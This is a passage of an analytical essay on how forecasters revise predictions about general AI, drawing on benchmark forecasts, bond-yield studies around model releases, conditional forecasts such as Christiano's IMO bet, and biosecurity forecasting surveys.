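Most landmark demonstrations are fairly weak evidence about general AI, with likelihood ratios of perhaps 1.3 to 3. In that range, the predicted errors are only a few points. People would greatly underweight very strong evidence. But the experiment told participants exactly how reliable each clue was, and nobody knows this for a new AI model. The reversals and jumps in AI forecasts could come mainly from misjudging the likelihood ratio.

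Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern in real markets. They could not observe the strength of news directly, so they used the time left before a question resolved as a proxy. News about a stock index is usually weak evidence of its value in three months but strong evidence of its value tomorrow. Prices of S&P 500 options moved too much when expiry was months away, and by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. Prices in more than 20,000 sports events followed the same broad pattern.

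AI forecasts fit this pattern reasonably well. Forecasters revised too little on benchmark questions that would resolve within a year or two, where each new score was strong evidence. On the AGI questions, which could stay open for decades, they made large revisions in 2020 and 2025 and later reversed them. If this explanation is right, the same people can revise too little after a new test score and too much on general AI. However, three-month options resolve far sooner than a question about the 2040s, so the comparison is a stretch, and forecasts for human-level AI before 2040 rose smoothly, which does not fit the pattern.

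### Small steps

The size of a good forecaster's revisions is a poor guide to how much other people should revise. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who answered geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament. The most accurate made frequent, small revisions. The average revision was 20 percentage points in this group and 11 among superforecasters, whom the researchers analyzed separately. Superforecasters also made about five forecasts per question, compared with two in the main group.

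Atanasov and colleagues found that small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, since people who started close to the right answer had less distance to cover. The finding doesn't mean that people should revise less when a new model appears. Someone who had put general AI in 2100 and then saw GPT-4 might have needed a large revision. Frequent revision was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts but strongly related to the accuracy of last forecasts.

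The researchers also simulated larger and smaller revisions for every forecaster. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the accuracy of people's last forecasts by only 0.3%, so on average these forecasters underreacted very slightly.

Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in data from the same tournament, which seems to contradict this result, but both can be true. A forecaster can revise too much in the early months of a question and still end up having moved too little towards the right answer, as the research on weak and strong signals would predict. The simulation used only final forecasts, so it would have missed the excess movement early on. Half of the tournament's questions lasted less than about three months, so most of its forecasters quickly learned how they had done, unlike people forecasting general AI.

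### Revisions that forecasters could have predicted

After GPT-4, many people began to worry about AI. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this made sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly, or if they had seen other unexpected evidence of danger, such as worried experts quitting their jobs. In his view, anyone who already expected systems like GPT-4 should have taken them into account beforehand.

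Carlsmith reports making this mistake himself. He knew that larger models had kept improving, and he had no particular reason to expect that to stop, but part of him was surprised when he first used the new models. He describes this as a gap between what he believed when he thought about it and what felt real.

A forecaster who makes a jump of this kind may be catching up on evidence they had ignored for years, rather than overreacting. In that case, the mistake was the delay, and the new forecast may be about right. A revision that corrects earlier neglect should last, while one driven only by excitement should fade. By that test, the 2022 and 2023 revisions look more like catching up than the 2020 revision does. The test isn't conclusive, because later news also affects whether a forecast lasts.

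According to Carlsmith, a person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives general AI a 20% chance by 2035 and is fairly sure they will reach 40% after the next few models should already be above 20%.

Even so, an estimate can be likely to rise without being mistaken. Carlsmith's example concerns a risk that arises only after something else has happened. Suppose a person thinks general AI has an 80% chance of arriving by some date and would then carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 8%. The estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 10% when general AI arrives, and a 20% chance of falling to zero when the date passes without it. A rise is four times as likely as a fall, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still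 8%.

### The case for faster progress

In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so a forecaster could reasonably have given it and the old trend equal weight. This explains part of the underestimation without appealing to psychology.

If AI models can now complete tasks lasting one hour and this time horizon doubles every 210 days, as on METR's long-run trend, it will reach 3.3 hours in a year. At the 2025 pace of one doubling every 135 days, it will reach 6.5 hours. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely would predict the average, 4.9 hours. If the faster trend continues, that forecast is a quarter too low, and the forecaster will gradually raise it toward the correct figure as new models appear, despite having done nothing wrong.

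The forecasts of people with more information or bolder assumptions support this reading. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months held up well if given six to eighteen months. They could see unreleased models, so outsiders' apparent slowness was probably due in part to a lack of inside information. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, written to describe unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

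Faster progress does not explain every error. Hypermind's forecasters gave too little weight to evidence that was already public when they forecast MMLU in 2022, and so did LEAP's experts when they forecast time horizons in spring 2026. In the GPT-3 episode, forecasters moved away from the dates that later looked better, which faster progress can't explain either.

The three readings probably each explain a different part of the record. The evidence for underreaction is strongest for benchmarks, where faster progress made the errors larger. Forecasters may have overreacted and then retreated on AGI dates in 2020 and 2025, but new forecasters joining or sensible changes of mind could have produced the same reversals. An unexpected speed-up is in practice a single event, so many forecasts that were too low during it are weaker evidence about forecasters' habits than the same number of errors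 spread over several decades would be.

### Bond yields around model releases

To isolate the effect of a release, a researcher needs a measure of expectations that changes daily, and many releases to average over. Andrews and Farboodi used the yields on US government bonds, which are the annual returns that investors accept for lending to the government. In theory, expectations about AI should affect these yields, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or think AI might kill them. The government would then have to offer higher yields to attract lenders.

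Andrews and Farboodi's original 2025 study covered 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released models, according to MIT Sloan. It compared yields over the 15 trading days before and after each release. Long-term yields fell, typically by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), the researchers reported in an article for a general audience. They stayed lower for weeks. When yields fall that much, a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end rises in price by about 2%, which is a lot for such a large market.

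In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. They dropped DeepSeek and added a longer window of 30 trading days on each side of each release. Yields again fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and the fall was still visible about six weeks after a release.

Bond yields also respond to inflation, central banks and much else, so the researchers checked whether the falls could be chance. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years and compared the results with those for the real releases. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, falls as large as the real ones were unusual in the shorter window (p = 0.04) but less so in the longer one (p = 0.13). The evidence that yields fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed down for six weeks.

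It is very hard to measure this way whether the revisions lasted longer than that. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so the next release often arrived before the previous one's window had closed. The researchers used a regression to separate overlapping windows, but it can fully separate them only if every release has the same effect.

Other events can also move yields around a release. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which alone could have sent investors into government bonds. The results stayed similar when Andrews and Farboodi removed any one date, but removing certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. News may have leaked, since some outsiders had early access to new models, but yields would also have fallen early if something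 else were pushing them down.

The AI explanation for the fall in yields is more convincing because the falls were linked to changes in forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether the median date on the strong AGI question moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases with an earlier date, but not around the 13 with a later one. In the shorter window, larger moves toward earlier dates also tended to accompany larger falls in yields, with a correlation of about 0.6 for 20-year bonds. This correlation disappeared in the longer window.

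### Why the direction is hard to interpret

Yields fell, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about AI will raise them. Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall with a standard model in which one typical investor stands for the whole economy. In that model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth rich countries have had recently. The researchers treat this total as a reason to look for other explanations.

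AI might make shareholders richer while the people who buy government bonds expect to earn less. Those people would then save more, and yields would fall even though the economy as a whole was expected to grow faster. Alternatively, AI's gains might go mostly to wealthy households, which save a large part of their income and need somewhere safe to put their savings.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return on them. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

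The kind of model seems to matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around open ones, which anyone can download. An investor could see both kinds of release as progress and still expect them to distribute money and risk very differently. A yield combines all these expectations, so even a well-measured reaction does not show whether investors now expect powerful AI sooner.

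The Metaculus dates in the study are easier to interpret, and they show that a single release does not reliably move forecasts earlier. Across the 30 releases, the median on the strong AGI question moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times. If each direction had been equally likely, a split at least this favorable to earlier dates would occur almost 30% of the time. This comparison slightly understates the releases' effect, because the median tends to move several weeks later in each window just from the passage of time. The probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose for ten of the same releases, fell for two and stayed the same for the other 18. For most of those 18, it was already above 95% and had almost no room to rise.

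## Deciding in advance how to react to the next demonstration

A forecaster can decide how to react to a demonstration before it happens by making a conditional forecast, which states what they will believe if the event happens and what they will believe if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the two answers, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the present forecast:

present forecast = P(event) × forecast if it happens + P(no event) × forecast if it doesn't.

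Anyone who states the present forecast, the event's probability and one of the two answers has therefore committed to the other answer.

### A revision written down in 2022

In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave it 8% and wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He did not say what he would believe without a gold, but the rule supplies the answer:

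0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%, so x ≈ 23.7%.

A gold would have raised his estimate by 15 points, and four years without one should have lowered it by just over one point. The bet was similarly lopsided, because a gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, while no gold was only 1.1 times as probable on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. He had also written that a gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problem, would move him somewhat less. The 2025 systems failed the hardest problem, so his plan implied an update to below 40%. His starting point of 25% was by then more than three years old, and a great deal had happened since. The likelihood ratio in his plan is more durable. Going from 25% to 40% implies a ratio of 2, which he could apply to whatever probability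 he held in July 2025.

Christiano should also have made part of the revision before July. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that in May Google had announced a model that solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad. If news like this had raised the chance of a gold to 60%, the rule would have given 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 23.7% ≈ 33.5%, so more than half of the revision should have come before the contest began.

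### Eighteen forecasters on AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how various results would change their views on AI speeding up AI research. The main question was whether progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so training a model with twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much counts as a fourfold increase.

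| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | little change | little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | more likely than not | some much more skeptical |

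AI mastering RE-Bench would change hardly anyone's forecast because many participants already expected it by 2027. The superforecasters' revision for month-long projects, from 8% to 18%, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If one person held both medians, they could give the month-long-project result at most a 44% chance (8/18), because a higher chance multiplied by 18% would exceed their present forecast of 8%.

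The experts' tiny revision is harder to interpret. They may have considered month-long projects weak evidence about acceleration, or they may have already expected AI to manage them. The two medians fit either explanation, but the explanations imply different forecasts if AI fails. An expert who gave the condition a 50% chance would lower their forecast only to 19.5% if it wasn't met, while one who gave it a 95% chance would lower theirs to 10.5%.

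METR concluded that month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, since the gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But there were few participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two different answers could change that conclusion. The groups also still disagreed widely about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that and doubted that general AI would have such effects quickly.

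### A condition that AI had already met

A conditional forecast is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether the condition holds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, written with the help of 57 virologists.

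Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already did as of April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition in the study, which involved long written questions about biological threats.

These experts were therefore wrong by five years or more about something within months of the present. Most of them had doctorates, usually in biology or medicine, but knowing virology well was evidently not enough to judge how well AI could answer questions about it. The generalists did no better. Epoch AI found a milder version of the problem in its survey on 2025, where the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Some respondents had stressed how hard the test was without extending the existing trend in scores.

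An AI can pass a troubleshooting test because it would help someone make a virus, or because the test is easier than laboratory work. The experts' 1.5% averages over both possibilities, so the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. A later trial gave some evidence for the second possibility. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial, in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Of those with AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

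Seventy-seven forecasters had predicted these results, and their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. So specialists had underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated how much it would help in the lab. The samples were small and the two studies surveyed different groups, but both errors were about what AI could do around the time of the survey. Before writing a conditional forecast, it helps to check the latest scores and what AI with those scores has achieved in practice.

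### A plan for a robot and a wardrobe

The most useful events to plan for have an uncertain outcome and would change the forecast a lot. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events by asking experts to build small networks of linked questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a similar search by 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance, and the skeptics gave it 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts most on average.

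A robot demonstration would suit someone forecasting the strong Metaculus question, because it includes a model car task. The event could be that, by 31 December 2027, an AI company publishes a video of a robot run by a general-purpose AI model assembling a flat-pack wardrobe from the printed instructions, in a home the robot has never entered before.

The wording has to be this precise. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster whose plan said only "a government restricts an AI model" would have had to decide afterwards whether to revise.

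The forecaster from the Riemann example gives a 38% probability to a fast world, where general AI has a 40% chance of arriving each year, and 62% to a slow one, where it has a 10% chance. The chance of general AI by the end of 2030, four years away, is 87% in the fast world and 34% in the slow one, or 54% overall. A probability for a fixed date is better for planning than a median date, because the consistency rule holds exactly for probabilities.

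Suppose first that the forecaster could see directly whether some company's robot has this ability by the deadline, and gives that a 50% chance in the fast world and 20% in the slow one. If a robot has it, the probability of the fast world becomes

0.38 × 0.5 / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.2) ≈ 61%,

and general AI by 2030 rises from 54% to 66%. If none does, the fast world falls to

0.38 × 0.5 / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8) ≈ 28%,

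and general AI by 2030 falls to 49%. The ability has a 31.4% chance overall, and 0.314 × 66% + 0.686 × 49% gives back the original 54%. (For simplicity, this assumes that the robot affects the forecast only by showing which world is real.)

But the forecaster will see only a video, and a company can film fifty attempts and publish the one that worked. Suppose companies publish a convincing video 90% of the time if the ability is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance of seeing such a video is then 55% in the fast world (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 34% in the slow one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

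People may also have helped the robot, for example by steering its arms from out of shot or sorting the screws beforehand. If this possibility raises the chance of a misleading video from 20% to 30%, the ratio falls to 1.4.

Finally, the ability may be real but narrow. A company could train a robot on thousands of hours of furniture assembly, and its success would be little evidence of progress on plumbing or nursing. If this route has a 15% chance of success in either world, whether or not general progress would have produced the ability anyway, the ratio falls to 1.3. Even specialists find it hard to judge how much to discount a result for narrowness. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected a factor of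 about 4.

| What the forecaster learns | Likelihood ratio | General AI by 2030 if yes | General AI by 2030 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the ability exists | 2.5 | 66% | 49% |
| Whether a video appears, allowing for selective publicity | 1.6 | 61% | 50% |
| The same, allowing also for human help | 1.4 | 59% | 50% |
| The same, allowing also for narrow training | 1.3 | 58% | 50% |
| Whether a robot passes an outside test, allowing for narrow training | 1.7 | 62% | 50% |

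In the outside test, reporters choose the house and the wardrobe, cut the robot's remote connection and watch every attempt. The last row assumes that a robot with the ability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 2% of the time. A pass would replace the video as evidence rather than add to it.

The finished plan is to move from 54% to 58% if the video appears, and then to 62% if a robot passes the test. The forecast drops to 50% if the robot fails or if no video has appeared by the end of 2027. All the inputs are invented, and another forecaster would choose others. But the three discounts cut the upward revision from 12 points to about 4 and hardly change the downward one.

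### Do people follow their plans?

The best direct evidence comes from psychology. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) describes a survey in which 1,096 psychologists read about published findings and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. Some of them also predicted what they would believe after various possible results from a large repeat of the original study. They read the real results 12 to 18 months later and estimated the probabilities again, without a reminder of their earlier estimates.

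| Average probability that the effect is real | Before | Predicted | After | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results that should lower it | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Results that should raise it | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

On average, the psychologists changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted, although McDiarmid had expected them to change less, to protect their old beliefs. In both directions, the changes were still much smaller than Bayes' rule required of someone who trusted the new results, and so were the changes they had predicted. But averages can match even if some individuals change more than they predicted and others less, and a replication comes with a sample size and a margin of error, which a product launch doesn't.

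An experiment suggests why such plans change forecasts too little. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) had people guess which of two bags a computer had drawn a colored ball from. Those who answered for a hypothetical color made errors more than 50% larger than those who had seen the ball, and moved their beliefs too little. Answering for both colors removed the extra error when the colors were equally informative, but not when one was more informative. The possible results of a landmark demonstration are usually not equally informative, as Christiano's updates of 15 points and one point show, so forecasters who write down both answers still need to check them against the consistency rule.

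Aina and colleagues deliberately left out weak evidence, which people overreacted to in other experiments. A plan for a weak demonstration like the wardrobe video, with a ratio of 1.3, may therefore help mainly by keeping a forecaster from overreacting.

There is little evidence on how people who forecast AI do this. Before a trial, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how different results would change their estimates of epidemic risk. Of the 65 who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues do not compare each person's revision with the one that person had stated beforehand, so the 30 who made no change may have ignored the result or may have already said it would not affect their estimate.

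Forecasters in the same survey first answered months after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median risk estimate was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. This suggests that meeting the virology condition did not raise their estimates fivefold, unless they would otherwise have started far lower. It doesn't show that anyone departed from a stated plan, because this was a different group and their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

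The institute's LEAP panel could provide a proper test. In spring 2026, its median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Once it is clear which scenario is closer, the institute could ask the same people again and compare each person's new forecast with their 2026 one.
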